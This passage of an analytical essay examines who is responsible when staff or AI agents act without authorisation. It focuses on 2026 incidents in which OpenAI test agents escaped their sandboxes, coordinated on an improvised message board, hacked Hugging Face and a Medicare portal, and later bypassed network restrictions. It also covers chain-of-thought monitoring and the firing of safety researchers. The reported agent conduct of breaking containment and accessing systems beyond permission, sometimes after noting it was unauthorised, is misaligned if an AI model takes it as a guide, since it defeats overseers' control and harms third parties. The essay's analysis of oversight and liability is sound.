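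Another former employee, the engineer Calvin French-Owen, described the pace of work at OpenAI in an essay published in July 2025, about three weeks after he left and a year before the break-in. The Vanguard's *Balancing Act* reports that he said the company had tripled its staff to more than 3,000 in a year. A small team had built its coding product, Codex, in seven weeks. He also credited many of its staff with working on real dangers such as biological weapons and self-harm, but wrote that the company published too little of that work.

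French-Owen's essay is good evidence that OpenAI worked fast, but The Vanguard's summary doesn't mention bonuses, promotions or praise for people who acted without approval. The summary does suggest that rapid growth could be an explanation, even without bad incentives. French-Owen wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly". When two-thirds of a company's staff have arrived within a year, someone who sees a strange event may not know whom to tell. That could be why the warning in late May did not reach the people who needed it in July, though OpenAI had another year to organise itself after French-Owen left.

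The link to commercial pressure would be more direct if there were evidence that someone left out monitoring, or restarted the tests, to save time or money. Monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise go to training or customers. Its cost is easier to measure than the disasters it prevents, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict too little of it. But OpenAI has not given cost as its reason for leaving these tests unmonitored, and it has not explained why it restarted them on 7 July.

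OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a launch date is slightly less likely to have been the cause. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was a commercial product. Neither OpenAI nor the reviewers mention a deadline for either test.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Similar incidents occurred at OpenAI's rivals, as would be expected if competition for the same customers and researchers led to the break-in. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that Anthropic's incidents dated back to April and arose from tests the company had misconfigured.

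These incidents make it harder to blame one careless employee or something peculiar to OpenAI's culture. But they don't show whether the common cause was commercial pressure or a technical mistake, because either would produce incidents at several companies. The companies use similar training methods and give their agents similar tools. If they all designed their sandboxes for weaker models, the sandboxes could all have failed at about the same time even if nobody was rushing.

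Some evidence points to the technology as a cause. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and cite an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to solve the problem.

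A better comparison would be with testers that have no products to sell, such as universities and government institutes. If they had as many break-outs when testing equally powerful agents, commercial pressure would look unimportant. It would look more important if they had far fewer while running similar tests on a similar scale. Counting the incidents that companies have announced isn't enough to show how much commercial pressure matters. Anthropic and Meta disclosed theirs only after OpenAI had, so there may be others that nobody has looked for or disclosed.

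The technical and commercial explanations also overlap. If companies underestimated how hard containment was, they made a technical error. Once they knew, they had to choose whether to slow down, and competition could affect that choice. OpenAI's restart on 7 July is ambiguous because its staff already knew that agents had gained control of an internal service, but its leaders apparently did not yet understand how serious this was.

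### What OpenAI changed

Despite competitive pressure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, and delayed its largest planned training run. It has not published how many people moved or for how long. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause lasted two weeks and the large run began again on 28 August, two days after the company published its findings.

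OpenAI's new monitoring rules may last longer. They require chain-of-thought monitoring whenever the company trains or tests a model with tool access that is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to justify continuing after an alert that severe.

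Suppose, for illustration, that pausing a test costs $50,000 and that one severe alert in 200 comes before a break-in costing $20 million. Continuing after an alert then has an expected cost of $100,000, twice the cost of pausing. But staff who always pause will do so unnecessarily 199 times out of 200, and their colleagues will notice every delay. A firm rule making pausing the default protects staff from having to justify each delay.

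OpenAI also changed what it rewards in its models, which can now score well by recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It has announced no comparable change to how it pays, promotes or praises its staff. Such a change was needed only if concerns about pay or reputation had discouraged staff from stopping the test. In that case, the new rules may weaken once they start to delay popular projects.

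### Where the five questions fit badly

Some agents generated text stating that the attack was outside their task and arguably unauthorised, and then continued. Others generated similar text and then left the message board. Whether these agents knew the attack was against the rules, in the sense that an engineer would, is a philosophical question that the records cannot settle. It is more useful to ask whether the staff knew they were breaking a rule, but OpenAI has published no rule from before the incident that required them to monitor these tests or to stop after such an alert.

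Nobody is known to have ordered the break-in. OpenAI's staff did tolerate lesser breaches by agents when they let the test continue on 27 June, and arguably again when they restarted it on 7 July, though by then they believed they had fixed the problem.

Training had rewarded the agents with high scores for similar behaviour, although the attack itself earned them nothing. There is no evidence that any employee gained from leaving the tests unmonitored or keeping them running.

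About 700 agents took part, but their behaviour is much weaker evidence than the same behaviour by 700 employees would be. Most were copies of one model with similar instructions, so they were closer to one person facing the same situation many times than to hundreds of people choosing independently. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta are better evidence that others did the same, because they involved different models and different staff.

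OpenAI repaired its internal service on 5 and 6 July, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. After the much larger repairs that followed the break-in, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This time OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools. If a dismissed employee's successor commits the same breach, there is reason to suspect the workplace, but a repeat by a new agent could equally mean that the models are very hard to contain. The fifth question therefore cannot separate the effect of incentives from the difficulty of the engineering in this case.

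## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

Five weeks after OpenAI published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in. OpenAI accused all three of breaking its rules on sensitive information, and they replied that they had been doing their jobs. If they are right, they took no unauthorised action.

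### The search for a leak

Korbak and Balesni studied how well people can supervise an AI model by reading its chain of thought, which works only if the model writes its reasoning down. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how, in the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.

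On 1 September The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company was looking for the source, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to delete automatically.

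About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal broke the news.

Greenblatt and the researchers deny leaking anything confidential to The Information. In their open letter of 8 October, Korbak and colleagues argued that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible, though an alarming article about such designs could also have helped a campaign against them. OpenAI did not accuse the researchers of being the article's source in its public statements of 1 and 9 October.

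### What each side says

The three researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for firing them. The table draws on their letter, interviews and posts on X, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes at length.

| | OpenAI's reason, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, through "unsanctioned channels" | "Talking to METR was my job" |
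| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He shared no company intellectual property and removed sensitive details from documents first |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

OpenAI told CBS News that the three researchers had mishandled information "outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). KJZZ reports that the company said they had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

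On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders published a statement, which Financial Express reprinted in full. They wrote that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied that the researchers' safety concerns had anything to do with the dismissals. A spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

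If OpenAI's account is accurate, the researchers have answered only part of the case against them. OpenAI has not described the rest publicly or, the researchers say, to them. Korbak says he was told the reason for his dismissal only in conversation and that "nothing was put in writing". OpenAI's leaders said they generally keep employment matters private. This is a fair reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't explain why the company would withhold them from the researchers. It may have had legal reasons to be careful. ByteDance, by contrast, took its accusations against its intern to court.

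### Were the reasons pretexts?

Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that the three researchers lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (Associated Press, 2026).

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought the stated reasons were weak and looked like pretexts because each person was given a different one at the same hour. He conceded that OpenAI's real motive was unclear. The different reasons are less suspicious now that the leak investigation is public, because investigators who search several people's phones and accounts may well find different breaches. Holding the meetings at the same time would also have kept any of the three from warning the others.

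Some facts make it less likely that OpenAI dismissed the researchers in retaliation for speaking out. According to the researchers, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and OpenAI is not known to have dismissed the other signatories. It also chose Korbak as its technical contact for METR. However, in that job he caused the company more trouble than someone who had only signed a petition. He complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

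The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak calls them a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley. If, hypothetically, 90 per cent of people who leak over Signal used the setting, and 60 per cent of researchers who leak nothing did too, finding it on a phone would multiply the odds of a leak by only 1.5. An initial suspicion of 10 per cent would rise to about 14 per cent. If only 5 per cent of innocent researchers used it, the suspicion would rise to about 67 per cent. OpenAI's investigators therefore needed to know how common the setting was among its staff. Deleting messages also harms innocent people, because it destroys the record that could have cleared them.

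Balesni has suggested a less sinister explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as saying that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". OpenAI had reason to be nervous after months of security incidents. The Free Press Journal reports that, weeks earlier, authorities had arrested someone accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms.

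OpenAI might have found a real breach and also been glad to lose a critic. The best way to test whether the breach was a pretext would be to check whether OpenAI kept other employees who had done the same thing but had caused its leaders less trouble, and nobody has published that comparison.

### When the job conflicts with the rule

Korbak's defence that talking to METR was his job addresses only part of the accusation. He used both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal to communicate with Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help analyse the records. OpenAI could have wanted him to talk to METR and still have objected to the app he used or to what he shared.

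Evaluators often need exactly what a general policy restricts. Suppose an evaluator asks why one model's reasoning is harder to follow than another's. An honest answer might reveal something about the model's design. The employee can refuse, which makes the review less useful; ask a manager about each question, which could stall an investigation that lasts only days; or decide alone how much to reveal, which risks breaking the policy.

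Whether sharing restricted information with METR would have been unauthorised depends on what OpenAI had delegated to Korbak. If OpenAI let him decide what METR needed, it could have been authorised. If his appointment left the general policy in force, he needed permission, however helpful the information would have been. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies in real time, which suggests that nobody had clearly settled the limits.

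Balesni's position is similar. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. He also says he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. But permission to discuss the proposal may not have included permission to send it, and he and OpenAI might disagree about what counted as a secret. Any written authorisation would show how much he could decide for himself.

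Anthropic announced clearer rules in October, when it gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems. It told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. Its employees can at least check a written list before answering a question. OpenAI's worry about its designs also seems reasonable, since a rival that was giving METR more access shared it.

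A third explanation is Luhmann's idea of useful illegality. OpenAI's managers might have known that close work with outsiders required more informal contact than the policy allowed, and tolerated that contact because they needed the work done. After an embarrassing leak, they could then have enforced the policy against people who had relied on their tolerance. Korbak and colleagues hint at something like this when they complain that conduct "considered normal last month" had become grounds for dismissal.

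Neither side fully accepts this explanation, because OpenAI does not admit tolerating a breach and the researchers do not admit committing one. The explanation also fails if the undisclosed breach was serious. If one of the researchers had given an outsider secret designs that the evaluation did not require, the breach would not have been useful to OpenAI and its managers would not have tolerated it, so the individual account would explain it better.

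Whether the conduct was high-risk depends on the same missing facts. Sending Greenblatt a proposal without company secrets could hardly have caused serious harm. Leaking a design could have deprived OpenAI of a commercial advantage and, if rivals copied it, helped spread models that are harder to monitor.

### What would settle the dispute

It is publicly known that the three worked with outsiders as part of their jobs, that Korbak used Signal, and that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. OpenAI has not made public what it believes they disclosed, to whom, or which policy it applied. The most useful document would be the written findings of its investigation, if they identify the information and quote the policy in force at the time. Readers would also need to see any instructions or permissions Korbak and Balesni had received. Even then, the findings might be inconclusive if OpenAI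 had to infer what the deleted messages contained.

Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, requested much of this in a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November. The members called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and accepted that the researchers had shared information with an outside group, but the three say none of it was confidential.

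The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, it is the most direct evidence that pressure to release products affected the monitoring. It would also make the researchers' suspicions more plausible, because executives would have put the schedule ahead of a safety warning, but it would not show why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

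### The effect on colleagues

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". Both are in dispute with the company, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm their accounts publicly. OpenAI replied that it would continue to be "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

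Staff can't easily rely on that promise when they don't know which mistakes the company will forgive. Wang says she accidentally opened one email, reported it within minutes and lost her job over it. OpenAI said that access was not the problem, which implies that she did something worse, but her colleagues don't know what. Some may conclude that it is safer not to report an accident.

The dismissals also give staff a reason to share too little with evaluators. OpenAI can punish an employee for revealing a secret, but it may never find out that an employee withheld something an evaluator needed to know. When a request is doubtful, refusing is therefore safer for the employee, even if the review suffers. Clear written permissions would reduce this problem, and the researchers asked for them in their letter. According to KJZZ, an internal OpenAI memo "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.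 If that agreement covered the request for clearer rules, OpenAI was conceding that its guidance on working with outsiders needed improvement, even if its general policy on sensitive information was clear.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. He welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators employee-like access.

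### The five questions

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies, while the researchers say the rules for the investigation were still being written. Both could be right if the company had a clear general policy but no finished guidance for people working with evaluators. The researchers had some warning that OpenAI punished leaks, since it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking in April 2024, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information.

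OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, and Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt. OpenAI did not address Balesni's claim in its statement of 9 October. There is no evidence that anyone in authority approved the more serious breach OpenAI alleges.

No report suggests that any of the three earned money or a promotion from the alleged breaches. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI encouraged its researchers to work with outside experts, and OpenAI praised the three in its statement for their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas", but neither the encouragement nor the praise amounts to a reward for disclosing secrets.

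OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outsiders, but it is not known how many of them used Signal or shared similar material. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a document on safety and security with outside researchers, which was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time", according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He also said the company had told him that a security memo he sent to the board was a major reason for his dismissal.

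His case is the closest thing to evidence that the problem recurs. If he and the three researchers broke the same rule, dismissing him did not stop the others, as the incentive account would predict. If such sharing was normal, OpenAI had failed for two and a half years to make its limits clear. But the claim that it was normal comes from people OpenAI dismissed, and two disputes in that time are few for a company with thousands of staff.

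## Whom law and company rules hold responsible, and which controls follow

OpenAI could dismiss three researchers without publishing its evidence or asking whether its own managers were partly at fault. Courts have less freedom, because they can hold a company responsible for an employee's actions only if a legal rule connects the two, and countries have quite different rules.

### When an employer pays for what its staff do

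In the civil law of England, the United States and many other countries, an employer has to compensate people whom its employees wrongfully harm in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Having forbidden the act is often no defence. In the English case of Limpus v London General Omnibus Company (1862), a bus company had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across a rival's path anyway and damaged the rival's bus. The company had to pay because the driver had been trying to win passengers for it, and so was doing his job, though in a way the company had prohibited.

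The engineer who marks her safety review as complete is in much the same position as the driver. If the chatbot then injures someone who has grounds to sue, her employer is unlikely to avoid liability by showing that she broke a rule.

The law treats an employee who acts for his own purposes differently. In 2014 an internal auditor with a grudge against his employer, the British supermarket chain Morrisons, published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Morrisons did not have to compensate them, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. If ByteDance's intern carried out the sabotage because of his grievance, his case looks more like the auditor's than the bus driver's.

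Whether a company must pay for an employee's misconduct can depend on the employee's purpose, so companies have a financial reason to describe misconduct as private. Strike 3 Holdings, which makes adult films, sued Meta in 2025, alleging that Meta had downloaded its films without permission to train AI models. Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the roughly 22 downloads a year traced to its corporate network were too few and too scattered for a training project, and that they suggested individuals were downloading films for personal use.

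That is a reasonable inference from 22 downloads a year, since a company collecting training data would want thousands of films quickly. But Strike 3 also alleged that Meta had used hidden addresses outside its own network, and if it did, 22 is an undercount. A motion to dismiss tests whether the allegations could support a claim, so a ruling on one can't establish who downloaded the films. Records showing whether the files went to someone's laptop or to a store of training data would be much better evidence of whether they were for personal use.

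### Whose state of mind counts as the company's

Criminal law is harder to apply to companies because most serious crimes require intention, knowledge or recklessness, and a company has no mind. American federal courts handle this problem much as civil law does. They can convict a company if an employee committed the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the employer.

English courts long treated only the conduct of very senior people as the company's own. In Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass (1971), a Tesco shop had charged more for washing powder than advertised because its manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager was too junior for his failure to count as Tesco's own. This rule protected larger companies more, because their directors rarely handle the details in which offences happen.

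Under the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is now guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it, whatever their job title. In its Crime and Policing Bill of 2025, the British government proposed extending the rule to all crimes, including hacking.

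Even in its wider form, the rule applies only if a senior manager is guilty, so it does little about executives who set a punishing deadline and avoid asking how their staff met it. Hudson and colleagues suspected that managers of rule-breaking workforces often prefer not to know, and a law that depends on what senior people knew gives them another reason not to find out.

### Australia's rule on corporate culture

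Australia's Criminal Code comes closest to writing into law the idea that a company's incentives can lead its staff to break rules. Under section 12.3, a court must attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" an offence. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, part of an official guide for lawyers, describes four ways to prove that authorisation or permission. Two concern the board and senior managers. Under the other two, prosecutors can prove that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that it failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey the law.

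The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice across the company or in the part of it where the events took place, so the culture of one team can be enough. A court can consider whether a senior manager had authorised a similar offence before, and whether the employee reasonably expected that a senior manager would have approved of this one. The Attorney-General's Department explains that a prosecutor can use such evidence to show that a company's unwritten rules allowed conduct prohibited by its written rules.

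This law would have applied well to Wells Fargo's false accounts. Staff broke written rules, but a prosecutor could have argued that the sales targets "led to" the breaches and that managers tolerated them. The law fits the case of the invented engineer less well. Her manager's thanks would be evidence of the team's culture, but skipping an internal review is not in itself a crime, and section 12.3 applies only when there is an offence to attribute.

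Lawyers disagree about whether a company can be at fault through its culture when no individual is at fault. The legal scholar Eric Colvin argues that fault may lie in the culture "even though it is not present in any individual". The Attorney-General's Department rejects this in its guide, using the example of a construction company that neglects safety. A crane driver breaches the safety standards and kills a worker. The company could be guilty of manslaughter, which requires only negligence. If a careless culture could also establish intention, the same facts would make the company guilty of murder, and the two crimes would no longer be distinct. Under the guide, the company has the intention or recklessness that murder requires only if the driver had it.

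The crane example is a persuasive argument for the official reading in murder cases, but it also shows a large gap in that reading. Section 12.3 would not cover a company that arranges its work so that no single employee ever knows enough to be guilty. The Australian government itself had doubts about the wider scheme. When it asked the Australian Law Reform Commission (2020) to review the rules on corporate crime, its instructions mentioned their complexity and the challenges of using them.

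A separate rule covers negligence and does not depend on what any individual knew. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence*, a prosecutor can point to inadequate management or supervision, or to a failure to provide "adequate systems for conveying relevant information to relevant persons" in the company.

### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent researching public healthcare spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that the agent had run into blocks while looking for information and also accessed three other government systems. The portal holds aggregate figures, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

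OpenAI discovered the breach around 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity after the Hugging Face attack. It took another month to tell the Australian agency that runs the portal, and did so by emailing a largely unmonitored inbox, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. The agency took five more days to alert the country's cyber-security authority.

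Some Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI Institute, said that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and that its officers should be held accountable. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) quotes him as adding, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." He took this position although his university has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI.

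The most obvious offence was written for humans. AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* identifies it as unauthorised access to restricted data, under section 478.1 of the Criminal Code. The prosecution must prove that the accused intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that the law cannot treat an AI agent as intending or knowing anything, because it is not a legal person. The prosecution would have to find both states of mind in a person or a company, which he thought would be very difficult if the agent had done something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

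No lawyer, official or court appears to have publicly applied section 12.3 to the incident. On the official reading, a prosecution relying on it would probably fail, because somebody at OpenAI would need to have intended the agent to enter the portal and known that it had no permission, and there is no evidence that anybody did. A prosecutor would first have to argue that whoever started the software caused the access, because the Attorney-General's Department's *Division 12* says that for most offences a company can act only through a human agent.

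Under Colvin's reading, a prosecutor would not need a guilty individual but would still need evidence of a culture that tolerated this kind of breach. OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue despite an alert on 27 June, but only events before the Medicare breach on 18 June could show what the culture was like at the time. One team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and two employees had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before July. If they did, a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI had put its release schedule ahead of watching its agents. That would still fall well short of permitting them to hack, and the Attorney-General's Department does not think that failing to prevent an offence is enough to count as permitting it.

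OpenAI's known failings look much more like corporate negligence. It supervised its agents too loosely, and by its own account the warning from late May never reached the people who needed it in July, which resembles the failure to convey information described in the Code. But the crime that best describes what its agent did, unauthorised access, requires more than negligence, so the corporate negligence rule can't be used with it.

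| Rule | What connects the company to the offence | Must some individual have had the guilty state of mind? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Act of 2023 | A senior manager committed an economic crime | Yes |
| Australia, section 12.3: board and senior managers | They committed or permitted the offence | Yes |
| Australia, section 12.3: culture | The company's culture encouraged or tolerated the breach, or did not require compliance | Yes, according to the official guide; no, according to Colvin |
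| Australia, section 12.4: negligence | Poor supervision or poor systems for passing on information | No, but only some offences can be committed negligently |
| Australia, proposed "failure to prevent" offence | The company did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model | No |

The Australian government has agreed to consider filling the gap with the offence in the last row, but has not committed to enacting it. In November 2026 it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that one was to consider criminal-law reforms, including an offence for a company that develops a model which engages in harmful conduct and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. Avinash Singh, a criminal lawyer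 quoted in *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026), questioned whether criminal law is equipped to hold companies accountable for behaviour they may be unable to predict.

The answer to Singh depends on what counts as a reasonable step. By June, OpenAI could have predicted that an agent with internet access might go somewhere it shouldn't, because one of its teams had already seen that happen, although nobody could have predicted that an agent would pick a Medicare portal.

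The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had opened no investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. They did not say that OpenAI had obeyed the law, so whether it broke the law remains an open question. When reporters asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

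In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), some legal experts say that American prosecutors would also face an extremely high burden in a criminal case over hacking by AI agents unless they had evidence that someone designed the models to hack. Civil claims may be easier. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion piece that favours prosecuting executives, describes a California law, AB 316, that stops a developer from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The developer can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

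### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is also hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. Each contributor can point out that the others did more, knew more or could have prevented the result.

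Thompson still wanted to hold individuals responsible, judging each person by what they had contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as not having known or having had no real choice. He rejected the habit of blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had little to do with the decision. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because an official who signed the order could then deplore the institution along with everybody else.

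A serious objection to the incentive account is that an investigation that ends with a finding about culture can spare managers from being questioned about their own decisions. People decided that OpenAI's agents could run unmonitored, and particular managers at Uber removed the second operator from the cars, though Arizona's prosecutors charged only the remaining operator. Kroll and colleagues' presumption of good faith is useful for getting engineers to talk, but it also makes it easier for managers to avoid such questions.

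The usual reply is that blaming the organisation does not reduce the blame its members deserve. Robert Nozick remarked that responsibility is not a bucket that empties as one hands it out. If a launch needs two signatures and both reviewers sign without reading, each is responsible for a launch they could have stopped alone. Neither reviewer's responsibility is reduced by the other's signature, and the manager who paid them per launch can be responsible as well.

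The reply works less well when no single person could have changed the outcome. If a launch needs approval from three of five reviewers and all five approve it, each can truthfully say that it would have gone ahead without her. Most people would still blame all five, since each took part in something she should have refused to do. That seems right, but it means giving up the simple test of whether a person's choice made the difference.

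Ignorance is a harder excuse to deal with. The OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May and the people who restarted the tests in July knew enough between them to stop, but perhaps no one person did. Colvin would say that the company could be at fault even if none of its members was. An investigator following Thompson's approach would look for whoever was supposed to make sure that the first team's warning reached the second, and if nobody had that job, would question the executives who organised the company that way.

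*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), suggests naming a "risk owner" in advance who is responsible for managing a particular risk. It also proposes oversight by the board and an independent audit function that can challenge decisions. A risk owner can't later claim that the risk was someone else's responsibility. But if the company gives someone the title without the authority to stop a launch, that person could become a scapegoat.

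### Controls for the person who would do it anyway

If the cause of an unauthorised act lies with the individual, the company needs to make the act harder or remove the person. The most direct way to make it harder is to limit access, which ByteDance apparently failed to do with its intern.

Two-person approval works differently, because it relies on the second person being willing to refuse. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 1 per cent of dangerous changes in an ordinary week. One week in ten is a rush before a launch, and the rate rises to 50 per cent. On average, one reviewer lets through about 5.9 per cent of dangerous changes. If two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only 0.35 per cent. But both face the same deadline, so the true figure is about 2.5 per cent, seven times as high, and nearly all of those failures come in the rushed weeks. A second reviewer from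 another team, whose bonus does not depend on the launch, is therefore a much better safeguard than one from the same team.

The control also has to be impossible to walk around, as the approval rules at Amazon and xAI were not.

Dismissing an employee removes one person and may frighten others. It can work when that person was unusual, but it achieves little when the next employee is under the same pressure, as at Wells Fargo.

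### Changing what people are paid for

Most of the evidence on pay comes from banks, where bad decisions eventually appear in the accounts as unpaid loans. Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David studied a large American bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made. Those officers made more and larger loans, and more of the loans defaulted. This suggests that reversing such a change should help, though the bank tested only the switch to volume-based pay.

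Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper (2015) tested one remedy, paying loan officers for the quality of the loans they approve. Officers from Indian commercial banks assessed applications for past loans whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Those who earned money for approving loans that had been repaid, and lost money for approving loans that had defaulted, examined the applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions.

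Regulators have often told banks to defer bonuses so that the money can be taken back when a loan fails. Deferral strengthens the threat of losing a bonus, but the same experiment suggests that it also makes the bonus a weaker reward. When Cole and colleagues postponed the officers' payments by three months, the incentives' good effect weakened, because people care less about money they will get later.

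Clawbacks, rules for taking back executives' bonuses if the accounts prove wrong, also have a mixed record. Lilian Chan and colleagues found that American companies had to correct their accounts less often after adopting clawbacks. In a later study, they found that managers at these companies had partly switched to other ways of improving their figures, such as cutting research spending, which did not count as misreporting and so did not trigger a clawback. Companies also chose whether to adopt these rules, and those that did may have been improving anyway.

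Deferring pay increases the amount an AI developer can take back, which was the weak point of penalties in the earlier calculation. That amount could be large, because senior AI researchers often hold shares worth far more than their salaries. But a clawback needs a trigger. A bank knows within a few years which loans have failed, whereas a skipped safety review may never cause visible harm. If the clawback depended on harm, the company would nearly always pay out the money. It would make more sense to recover pay when an audit finds a breach than to wait for an accident.

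Some evidence from the same industry supports independent oversight. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) found that American banks whose risk managers had more independence and seniority before the 2008 financial crisis took fewer extreme risks and had fewer bad loans during it. These banks may have been more cautious to begin with and appointed strong risk managers for that reason. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to adjust for this statistically, but they could not rule it out because banks choose their own risk managers.

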